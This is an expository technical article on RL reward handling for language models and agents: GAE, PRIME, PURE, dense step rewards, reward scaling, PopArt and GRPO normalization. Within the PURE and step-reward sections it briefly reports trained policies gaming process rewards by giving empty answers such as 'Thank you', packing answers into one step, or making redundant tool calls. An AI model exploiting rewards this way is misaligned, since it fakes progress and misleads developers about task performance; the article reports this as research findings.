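$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

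The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate uses one reward and relies on the critic for everything after it. At 1, it is the full discounted return minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisier but doesn't require an accurate critic. Schulman and colleagues point out that $\delta_t$ is itself a shaped reward, with the critic's predictions as the potential. GAE shapes the rewards and then applies the steeper discount $\gamma\lambda$.

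With the common choices $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the steeper discount is 0.9405 per step. A $\delta$ at the end of the 200-step episode counts toward the first action with a weight of 0.000005, compared with 0.135 from $\gamma$ alone. A dense reward for the first action counts at full weight. The final reward influences early actions mostly through the critic. Once the critic has learned which states tend to lead to success, moving into one produces a positive $\delta$ immediately. With an accurate critic, $\lambda$ below 1 introduces no bias. But when successes are rare, the critic in a new run can't yet predict them well, so the policy learns mainly from the dense reward.

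In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) observed the consequences in models that write long chains of reasoning. They used $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so the final reward has a weight of 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end and practically zero at a thousand. The reward's weight in the critic's training targets shrank in the same way, which kept the critic from learning to pass the reward back to earlier tokens. The team trained the critic on its own before the main run and set $\lambda = 1$ for it, while keeping a smaller value for the policy. The model's score on the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and both changes were necessary.

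The pretraining addressed a different error. The team had initialized the critic from a reward model, which gave lower scores to unfinished answers. The predicted value therefore rose as an answer grew, so every token seemed to improve the answer. This error acted like an unintended dense reward. It accumulated most in the advantages of early tokens, and the model's answers became shorter.

### PRIME: scoring every token

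Many language-model projects combine a final correctness check with scores for individual steps from a process reward model. Training such a model usually requires labels for each step. PRIME, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, needs only the correctness of finished answers. It trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ and gives token $y_t$ the reward

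$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ a constant. The sum of these rewards over a whole answer is trained to predict, as log-odds, whether the answer is correct. For answer $i$ of $K$ to the same prompt, the advantage at token $t$ is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_o(y^j)$$

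Here $r_o$ is the correctness check and $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the average token reward of answer $j$. PRIME computes the two returns separately and adds them without dividing either by a standard deviation.

Both reward streams have a nominal coefficient of 1, but their influence differs and changes during training. In the main experiment, $\pi_\phi$ starts identical to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every token reward is zero and only the check contributes. Later, the token rewards sum to about 2.2 for an answer to which the reward model assigns a 90% chance of being correct, and about −2.2 for one to which it assigns 10%. That gap of 4.4 is more than four times the gap between a right and a wrong answer on the check.

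Starting from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, PRIME took 40% as many steps as a run with the check alone to reach the same training reward, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME was still about twice as fast overall. The reward model had to be updated during training because a fixed one became less accurate as the policy's answers changed.

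Another of the team's experiments helps to explain where the gain comes from. Let $v(y_{<t})$ be the sum of the token rewards before token $t$, and $v(y)$ the sum over the full answer. Cui and colleagues compared using $v$ as a baseline with using the token rewards as rewards, with $\gamma = 1$:

$$A_t = r_o(y) - v(y_{<t}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t = r_o(y) + v(y) - v(y_{<t})$$

The version with token rewards, on the right, did much better. The two versions differ only in $v(y)$, the reward model's score for the finished answer. The term $v(y_{<t})$ does not change the average update because it does not depend on the token chosen at $t$. On average, the better version therefore trains on a blend of two end-of-answer rewards, the check and a learned grader's score. Spreading the grader's score over the tokens affects only the noise. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*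 (2026) derives a similar result for potential-based scores under GRPO, where the differences along an answer cancel and leave the final score as a bonus. Because this final score is not zero, the bonus can influence the policy like any other reward.

### PURE: what happens when step scores add up

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on human labels for individual reasoning steps and found that adding up its scores ruined training. In their example, a nine-step answer ends up wrong. The first three steps are general thinking and score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six do the calculation, and several of them score below zero. Summing the rewards from each step onward gives the thinking steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, before any baseline is subtracted, and gives all six calculation steps negative advantages. Training on such answers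 teaches the model to produce general thinking steps without solving the problem.

Their method, PURE, values an answer by its worst step. It multiplies each step's score $r_i$ by a weight,

$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\, r_i$$

and then adds up the results as usual. When the temperature $T$ is close to zero, only the lowest score keeps its value. The total then stays within the range of a single score however many steps there are, and steps after the worst one get no credit or blame from it. In the nine-step example, with $T = 1$, every step gets a negative advantage, and the first incorrect step gets the most negative. Averaging is another way to remove the effect of length. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that mixes the average step score with correctness. But the wrong answer's average is still positive, at 0.28, while its minimum is −0.70.

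PURE places each transformed score on the last token of its step. Let $G_{i,t}$ be the discounted sum of these scores from token $t$ of answer $i$ onward, and $c_i$ the result of the correctness check. The advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = (c_i - \bar c_{-i}) + (G_{i,t} - \bar G_{-i})$$

where $\bar c_{-i}$ is the average check result of the other answers to the same prompt. To get $\bar G_{-i}$, the code adds up $G$ over all tokens of the other answers, then divides by the number of those answers and by the maximum answer length. This subtracts the same baseline at every token. Cheng and colleagues first tried subtracting the other answers' average step reward at each step, which is close to what PRIME does per token. If that average is 0.05, an answer with a total of 0.3 keeps 0.2 if it has two steps but falls to −0.2 if it has ten. The model learned to put everything into one enormous step.

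With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even in a run that also used the correctness check on a tenth of the problems. By step 80 the average benchmark score was around 30, below the original model's 39.5. With the worst-step rule, the average score was 49.3 with process rewards alone, 48.3 with the correctness check alone, and 53.3 with process rewards plus checks on a tenth of the problems. Nearly all of the gain from combining them came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, all three averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. In a general-purpose model of the same size, the combination improved scores more evenly across benchmarks.

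The worst-step rule delayed the model's exploitation of the process rewards but did not stop it. With process rewards alone, scores on the check dropped sharply at training step 270, as the model began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." A separate run used both rewards but doubled the process rewards, and its training collapsed at step 365. The immediate cause was long, repetitive answers that the check accepted as correct, so the larger weight may not have been the only problem.

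### Step scores in 2026

Several newer methods score steps by changes in potential. *SHAPE* (2026) does this for mathematical reasoning, with a discount that depends on each segment's length. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts and turns one-step differences into an advantage signal. If code adds such a difference directly to a step's advantage without summing the later differences, the potentials do not cancel and the coefficient matters again. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats potential-based shaping only as a model of a good step reward, because the true value function is unknown.

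Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a dense reward in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They cut each answer to a mathematics problem at five points, sampled up to four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the share of correct continuations. In one study they normalized this credit, multiplied it by a coefficient, and added it to the usual GRPO advantage. With coefficients from 0.25 to 1, accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of training on the final answer alone, but with a coefficient of 5 it was 12.4 points lower. The dense reward's gradient still had almost the same direction as an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient, so checking the direction would not have revealed the problem.

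In the main setup, the dense reward led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates, but the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, training on the final answer alone made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. PRIME avoids this overhead because its token rewards need no extra samples.

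In longer tasks, a step reward can help at first and do harm later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A language model scored every turn. The code compared each score with those at the same turn in other attempts, then added the result to the outcome advantage with a coefficient of 0.5. It did not sum the scores over turns, so an episode did not earn more just for being longer. The step rewards initially improved tool use. As training continued, they kept rising while task completion and outcome scores fell, and the agent made more and more redundant tool calls.

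Reducing the coefficient to zero between updates 20 and 30 preserved the early gains and gave an overall score of 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone. Most of the benefit came from the longest type of task, which averaged more than 60 turns under outcome-only training. The score on those tasks was 0.201 with outcome rewards alone, 0.239 with a constant coefficient and 0.293 with the declining one.

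## What do running reward scales and PopArt change?

Rewards in Atari video games range from single points to many thousands. DQN, an agent DeepMind published in 2015, learned many of these games with the same settings by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes the effect in Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost is worth up to 1,600 points but earned the agent no more than a pellet after clipping. If pellets and ghosts count as two reward streams, clipping set their ratio to one to one. When all rewards are positive, an agent trained this way learns to score often, regardless of how many points each event is worth.

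Clipping rewards works well in many games because frequent scoring and high scores go together. In Time Pilot, an agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly for a large bonus, but it scored less in the long run than an agent with clipped rewards that shot at everything. However, in *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) name Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve. Clipping still had the highest average score of the methods they compared on a standard agent.

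### Dividing by a running scale

Common PPO code divides rewards before it clips them. It keeps a rolling discounted sum of past rewards,

$$\tilde R_t = \gamma \tilde R_{t-1} + r_t$$

and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of these sums so far. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* points out that the code does not subtract the mean. Subtracting it would add the same constant to the reward at every step, which can change how long the agent prefers an episode to last.

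That study trained simulated walking robots with every combination of four code-level additions and found that reward scaling had a significant effect. But the scale may not need to adapt. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on three such robots, but that multiplying rewards by a well-chosen constant worked just as well.

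An adaptive scale can greatly enlarge the reward for a rare success. Suppose an agent earns 0 in 9,999 one-step episodes and 1 in the next. The standard deviation of all 10,000 rewards is 0.01, so dividing by it turns the success into 100. In general, the first success after $n-1$ failures becomes about $\sqrt n$. If the code calculates the scale before it includes the success, the result is even larger, because the divisor is only the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In this example, clipping at 10 would reduce either result to 10. As the agent improves, the scaled reward for each success shrinks, to 7.1 at a success rate of 2% and 2 at a rate of 50%.

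A dense reward in the blend changes this, because it keeps the standard deviation away from zero. In the programming example, with coefficients of 0.8 for the tests and 0.2 for the grader, the divisor is 0.051 at the first pass in 10,000 programs. A passing program's blended reward of 0.92 becomes 18, and a failing program's 0.10 becomes 2. Both are divided by the same number, so the ratio of the coefficients is still four to one. Clipping, however, weakens the sparse reward most when passes are rarest. At the first pass, a limit of 10 removes almost half of the passing program's reward and none of the failing one's. Once half of the programs pass, the divisor is 0.40 and a passing program gets 2.3, so the limit no longer matters.

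A running scale can also change too slowly or at the wrong time. *K-Score* (2026) argues that running averages are heuristics that work poorly when the policy's progress shifts the rewards, and replaces them with a Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), agents earn rewards for gaining influence over their future. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game, agents learned to gain significantly less influence with normalization throughout training than with a schedule that varied the amount of normalization. The choice made little difference in continuous control tasks.

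### How PopArt preserves predictions

Rescaling also disturbs the critic. If the divisor doubles, the critic's learned predictions become twice as large as they should be. Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") in 2016. It changes the scale and corrects the predictions at the same time.

The critic's last layer multiplies a feature $h$ by a weight $W$ and adds an offset $b$, which gives a normalized prediction. Multiplying by the scale $\sigma$ and adding the mean $\mu$ converts it back to real units:

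$$V = \sigma (W h + b) + \mu$$

When a new target $Y$ arrives, such as an observed return, PopArt first updates a running mean and a running mean of squares with step size $\beta$:

$$\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu' = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$$

It then chooses a new weight and offset so that the real prediction stays the same for every possible $h$:

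$$\sigma'(W'h + b') + \mu' = \sigma(Wh + b) + \mu$$

The terms with $h$ must match, so $\sigma'W' = \sigma W$. The remaining terms must match too, so $\sigma'b' + \mu' = \sigma b + \mu$. Solving for the new values gives

$$W' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}W, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Only after this correction does the critic learn from the target, which is now $(Y - \mu')/\sigma'$.

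For example, let $\mu = 10$, $\sigma = 5$, $W = 0.6$ and $b = -0.2$. A state with $h = 2$ has a normalized prediction of 1 and a real prediction of 15. A target of 20 then arrives, with $\beta = 0.2$. The mean rises to 12 and the mean of squares rises from 125 to 180, so the new scale is $\sqrt{180 - 144} = 6$. The formulas give $W' = 0.5$ and $b' = -0.5$. The normalized prediction falls to 0.5, and the real one is 6 × 0.5 + 12 = 15, as before. Without the correction, it would have risen to 18, and the predictions for all other states would also have changed.

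Because PopArt updates the scale first, it also limits the effect of an unexpectedly large target. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that a normalized target never exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in size, which is about 100 for $\beta = 0.0001$. The first success after a long run of zeros reaches this limit. If $\mu = \nu = 0$ before a target $Y$ arrives, the new mean is $\beta Y$ and the new scale is $Y\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$. The $Y$ cancels when the target is normalized, so a first reward of 1 has the same effect as a first reward of 1,000.

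The researchers tested the method on rare large targets by training a small network to convert binary numbers to integers. The numbers were below 1,024, except for 65,535, which appeared once every 1,000 examples. Plain gradient descent needed such small steps to remain stable at these spikes that it learned little between them. Adaptive scaling without the correction learned faster, but each spike spoiled its predictions for small numbers. PopArt avoided both the slow learning and the spoiled predictions.

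*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* replaced clipping with PopArt in an improved version of DQN and tested it on 57 Atari games. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 games, and the median difference was 0.4 percentage points, but performance on individual games changed dramatically. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent began to hunt ghosts. Clipping had given ghosts and pellets the same reward. PopArt kept training stable without clipping, so the agent could learn from the original ratio between the two rewards, which PopArt's single scale does not change.

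A later test suggests that PopArt protects against very large rewards but not very small ones. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained a standard agent on Catch, a simple game, with rewards multiplied by either 1,000 or 0.001. PopArt raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 at the larger scale, but at the smaller scale the agent played almost at random with or without it.

### One scale for the sum or one for each stream

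Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended the method to agents with a separate policy. The policy update uses the normalized return minus the critic's normalized prediction, and the mean cancels:

$$\frac{G - \mu}{\sigma} - \frac{V - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{G - V}{\sigma}$$

The policy therefore learns from the ordinary advantage divided by $\sigma$.

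They trained one agent on all 57 Atari games at once and gave each game its own mean and scale. Their measure was the median score across games, with a random player at 0% and a human at 100%. With clipped rewards, PopArt raised it from 59.7% to 110.7%. With unclipped rewards, the agent without PopArt reached 0.3% and the agent with it 107.0%. No single agent had previously exceeded the human level on this benchmark. Giving each game its own value prediction without rescaling did slightly worse than the original agent, so the gain came from the scales. Clipping had not been enough because games also differ in how often they pay rewards. (The code updated the network before the scale, so van Hasselt and colleagues' limit on a first large target did not apply.)

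Games are separate tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to two rewards for one action. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the advantages of the two streams. A single PopArt scale for the summed reward gives

$$\frac{w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2}{\sigma}$$

and the balance stays as it was. With one scale per stream, the policy learns from

$$\frac{w_1}{\sigma_1}A_1 + \frac{w_2}{\sigma_2}A_2$$

and the balance depends on $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, which change as the policy improves. The table compares the two for the programming example at three pass rates. The exchange rate is the number of points of grader score that count as much as one passed test suite. The spread ratio is the weighted standard deviation of the test results divided by that of the grader's scores.

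| Pass rate | Exchange rate, one scale | Spread ratio, one scale | Exchange rate, two scales | Spread ratio, two scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4 | 0.7 | 22 | 4 |
| 2% | 4 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

A single scale keeps the value of a pass in grader points constant, but the tests' share of the variance rises with the pass rate. Separate scales keep the ratio of the tests' spread to the grader's constant, but a pass loses more than nine tenths of its value in grader points as the pass rate rises. The single scale suits an engineer who chose 0.8 and 0.2 to set what a pass is worth, while separate scales suit one who wanted the tests to vary four times as much as the grader.

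Separate scales can fail to balance the reward streams for two reasons. First, PopArt's predictions are available in real units, so code can calculate each stream's advantage in those units and then add them. The separate scales then help only the critic and leave the policy's balance unchanged. Second, the scales measure how returns vary across all situations, while the policy learns from differences within one. If the grader that gives about 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.3 on hard ones scores equal numbers of both, with a spread of 0.05 within each prompt, its scale is about 0.30. Dividing by that scale leaves advantages with a spread of only about 0.17.

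*FLOORA* (2026) rescales only one reward stream when training a language model for architectural design. Its reward combines a learned score with bounded checks of geometry and function. Without normalization, the learned score grew much larger than the checks, and geometric correctness remained substantially worse. A moderate normalization setting of 3 gave the best overall result, while a setting of 10 worsened the results on both checks.

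### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues divide the critic's one-step errors, $\delta = R + \gamma V' - V$, where $V'$ is the prediction for the next state. This leaves the predictions in real units, so they don't need the PopArt correction. They divide by an estimate of the size of early errors, which they compute from the rewards and returns alone. Dividing by the recent size of the errors themselves would magnify the remaining noise as the critic improves.

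For the derivation, they rewrite the error as $R + \gamma(V' - V) - (1-\gamma)V$ and treat the three parts as roughly independent. They then replace the statistics of $V$ with those of observed returns $G$, which should have a similar scale early in training, and drop the smaller terms. The result is

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(R) + \operatorname{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

The discount $\gamma$ varies because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. For undiscounted episodes of $T$ steps, its variance is about $1/T$. The second term gives even a constant reward a scale, because the return from a constant reward still depends on the time remaining.

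If 2% of 200-step episodes end with a reward of 1, the reward arrives on one step in 10,000, and $\operatorname{Var}(R)$ is about 0.0001. The second term is 0.02/200, also 0.0001, so $\sigma$ is 0.014. The standard deviation of the undiscounted returns is 0.14, ten times as large. Return-based scaling therefore amplifies a reward more if it arrives all at once after many steps without reward.

For a first success, Schaul and colleagues divide by the largest of three numbers: the running $\sigma$, the noise in an untrained critic's predictions (typically 0.01), and the $\sigma$ of the current batch. In the earlier example with 9,999 failures, a batch of 128 one-step episodes with a single success has a $\sigma$ of 0.088, so the success becomes 11 instead of 100.

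The method was tested on 57 Atari games, with one run per game. It made no meaningful difference for an agent with a single value prediction, mainly because the Adam optimizer already canceled the scale. It greatly improved an agent with ten predictions, or heads, on a shared network, covering five discount factors for both clipped and unclipped rewards. These results match the arithmetic, since Adam cancels a common divisor but cannot cancel separate ones. A separate algorithm picked one head to control each episode, rather than blending the rewards. The experiment therefore shows that balanced errors help a shared network learn several predictions, but not that they improve a compromise between rewards.

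PopArt with one scale per head also helped, though its median score was far lower. Its fast adaptation was a weakness in Asterix, where the score counter resets at one million and the agent receives this as a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's scale jumped and performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling stayed stable because it averages over all past data. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) later used scaled errors as one of three normalizations that keep training stable.

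### DreamerV3 and a lower limit on the divisor

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* to collect diamonds in Minecraft from sparse rewards, without human examples. They wanted the same settings to work in every environment. These settings include the weight of an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choices.

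The agent measures the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch and smooths it over time to get a range $S$. It then divides advantages by $\max(1, S)$, which shrinks them only when $S$ is greater than 1.

If only 2% of returns are 1 and the rest are 0, both percentiles are 0, so $S$ is 0 and the divisor is 1. A success therefore stays at 1, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would raise it to 7.1. Hafner and colleagues argue that scaling up small returns also amplifies errors in the critic's predictions, which can outweigh the entropy bonus and stop the agent from exploring. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise recommends a limit on the standard deviation when rewards are sparse and pass/fail.

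The choice of units still matters because the divisor cannot fall below 1. A reward of 0.001 for success is therefore not scaled up. A reward of 1,000 that arrives in 2% of returns is also left undivided, because it is too rare to affect the percentiles. When rewards are blended, the divisor applies to their sum, so the method balances rewards against the entropy bonus but not the reward streams against each other.

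In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added percentile scaling to PPO. It improved Atari scores slightly without reward clipping and lowered them slightly with clipping. They kept PPO's usual normalization of advantages. If that step came last, it would cancel most of the effect of a common divisor, which may be why the differences were small. With all of DreamerV3's techniques and no clipping, PPO recovered most of the performance it had with clipping alone.

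### Random Network Distillation: a sparse score and a dense bonus

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) added a dense reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. One neural network with random, fixed parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The added reward is the second network's prediction error, which is large for new screens and shrinks as they become familiar.

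The two streams go through different processing:

| | Game score | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 1 |
| Discount factor | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Clipping | −1 to 1 | None |
| Divisor | None | Running standard deviation of novelty returns |
| Returns stop at "game over" | Yes | No |

The relative weight of the two rewards depends on their discounts as well as the nominal two-to-one ratio. From 300 steps away, a clipped game reward of 1 is worth 2 × 0.999³⁰⁰, or 1.48. With the novelty bonus's discount of 0.99, it would be worth 0.10, about 15 times less. In the experiments, raising the game score's discount from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising the bonus's discount as well made it worse.

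A separate critic head predicts the return from each reward stream, and the agent adds the two advantages. Separate heads do not by themselves rebalance the two rewards. When both streams had the same discount and stopped at the end of the game, one head predicting their sum did slightly better than two separate heads. Burda and colleagues kept two because streams with different discounts and endings need separate heads. *When should agents explore?* (2021) also gave the novelty bonus its own head, but used the same discount for both rewards and applied return-based scaling to each head.

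The divisor keeps the novelty bonus at a similar size across games, but how quickly it adapts determines whether the bonus can fade. An average over all past data changes slowly, so the normalized bonus shrinks as the agent runs out of new places. A scale based only on recent data would bring the leftover prediction errors back to full size. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to reduce a separate problem, inconsistency in the raw bonus, by replacing the fixed outputs with samples from a random distribution.

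The combined agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 1,859 on Venture, while PPO without the bonus averaged 2,497 and 0. On Solaris the two were about equal, and on Pitfall! neither found a positive reward. Results on Montezuma's Revenge varied a lot between runs, partly because a single early choice, such as which way to leave the first room, can decide the outcome.

The agent also rarely completed the game's first level, which has four keys and six doors. The player has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving two easier doors closed and giving up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues concluded that the novelty bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost reward.

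## What does group normalization do to a rare success?

A running scale depends on past rewards, so a success after a long run of failures can become very large. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a mathematics model, uses no past rewards and no critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of $G$ answers and calculates a new mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from their rewards alone. An answer with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

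$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of the answer receives this same advantage.

Suppose the test suite is the only reward, and a fraction $\hat p$ of the group's programs pass. The mean is then $\hat p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the advantages are

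$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

If one program in eight passes, it gets $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.65, and each failing program gets about −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation roughly triples both numbers, from 0.875 and −0.125. The exact values depend on how the code computes the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) lists among the influences on GRPO's estimates. Averaging the squared differences over seven instead of eight gives 2.47 and −0.35. This choice scales every group of eight by the same factor, so it does not affect the balance between prompts.

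| Passing programs out of 8 | Chance at a 2% pass rate | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 13.9% | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The number of points given for a pass doesn't affect the advantages. Scores of 1,000 for a pass and 0 for a failure, or 1 and −1, give the same advantages as 1 and 0. A coefficient on the reward therefore has no effect when it is the only reward in the run.

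The advantage of a success also has an upper limit of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which it reaches when every other answer fails. In a group of eight, a lone pass gets 2.65 whether the model passes 2% of the time or once in a million attempts. In a group of 64, it would get 7.9. Passes and failures always have equal total weight. In the group of eight, for example, one advantage of 2.65 balances seven of −0.38.

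### Groups that teach nothing

In the 85% of groups where all eight programs fail, every advantage is zero. Successes are rare, but nearly every one gets the maximum advantage, because 93% of the groups that contain a passing program contain exactly one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how often groups have zero variance, using 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had attempted 64 times each. Their estimate was 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. On 11% of the problems, the model's 64 attempts were all correct or all incorrect.

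They also proved an exact formula for how much a mixed group contributes. If $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the group's correct answers more probable, and $\bar s_-$ the same for the incorrect ones, the group's first update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Without the division by $\sigma$, a group's influence would scale with $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. If the directions differ equally in both groups, a group with one pass in eight has 66% as much influence as an evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. The division therefore increases the relative influence of rare successes, but an evenly split group still has the most influence.

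### The arcsine objective

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the training maximizes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked this out for pass/fail rewards. Let $p$ be the policy's true pass rate on a prompt. With a very large group, the observed standard deviation equals the true one, and the average update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

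since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts. Without the division, it would raise the average pass rate itself.

The arcsine function is steepest at its two ends. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 2% to 3% increases the objective by 0.064, and so does raising it from 97% to 98%. Raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.020, so each percentage point counts about three times as much on a very hard or very easy prompt as on a medium one.

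The effect is weaker in small groups, because a hard prompt's groups often contain no success. Davis and Recht's formula, which works for any group size, shows that in groups of eight, a small increase in the pass rate counts 1.4 times as much at 2% as at 50% (2.57 versus 1.86 per unit). The large-group formula gives 3.6 times. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs a group of 69 answers for the average update to reach 95% of its large-group size, while a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11.

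Hard prompts get extra weight per percentage point, but they don't necessarily dominate training, because a low pass rate is also harder to move. The gradient of $p$ tends to shrink in proportion to $p(1-p)$. In large groups, the total push on a prompt is then proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.14 at a 2% pass rate and 0.5 at 50%. Without dividing by the standard deviation, these values would be 0.02 and 0.25.

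Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain pass rate. On a single prompt, the two objectives have the same optimum, because one rises whenever the other does. A model capable of solving every prompt would also reach the same optimum under both. The choice matters when a model's limited capacity forces trade-offs between prompts, or when training ends early. Fine-tuning only on correct answers instead comes close to maximizing the logarithm of the pass rate, which gives hard prompts far more weight and easy prompts no extra weight.

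Bay and Yearick tested the effect on speed in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single parameter. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the initially hardest quarter of prompts reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Part of that gap may come from step size, because dividing by a number no larger than 0.5 at least doubles every update. Adam would mostly cancel this effect in a real run. The prompts also shared no parameters, so improving on one could not worsen performance on another.

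### The dispute over the divisor

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, regard the extra weight on easy and hard prompts as a bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses $R_i - \mu$ as the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation. It also removes GRPO's division by answer length, which weakened the penalty per token on long wrong answers. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, its wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. Because they removed both divisions at once, we can't tell from this experiment what effect removing the standard deviation had on its own.

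A compromise is to keep the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_{\text{group}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

Every prompt then has the same divisor, so the relative weights within a batch are the same as in Dr. GRPO. If half of the prompts in a batch have a 2% pass rate and half have 50%, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.34. A lone pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.55, and a pass in an evenly split group gets 1.46. GRPO would give them 2.65 and 1.

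In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give three arguments for dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. First, a group's standard deviation depends on the same few rewards that it divides, which biases the estimate. Second, rewarding an answer for beating others in its group encourages overfitting to particular prompts. Third, a group's standard deviation can come close to zero, which they say makes the advantages explode. However, the advantages cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ for any set of rewards, graded or pass/fail. A tiny standard deviation instead makes trivial differences between graded scores count as much as large ones.

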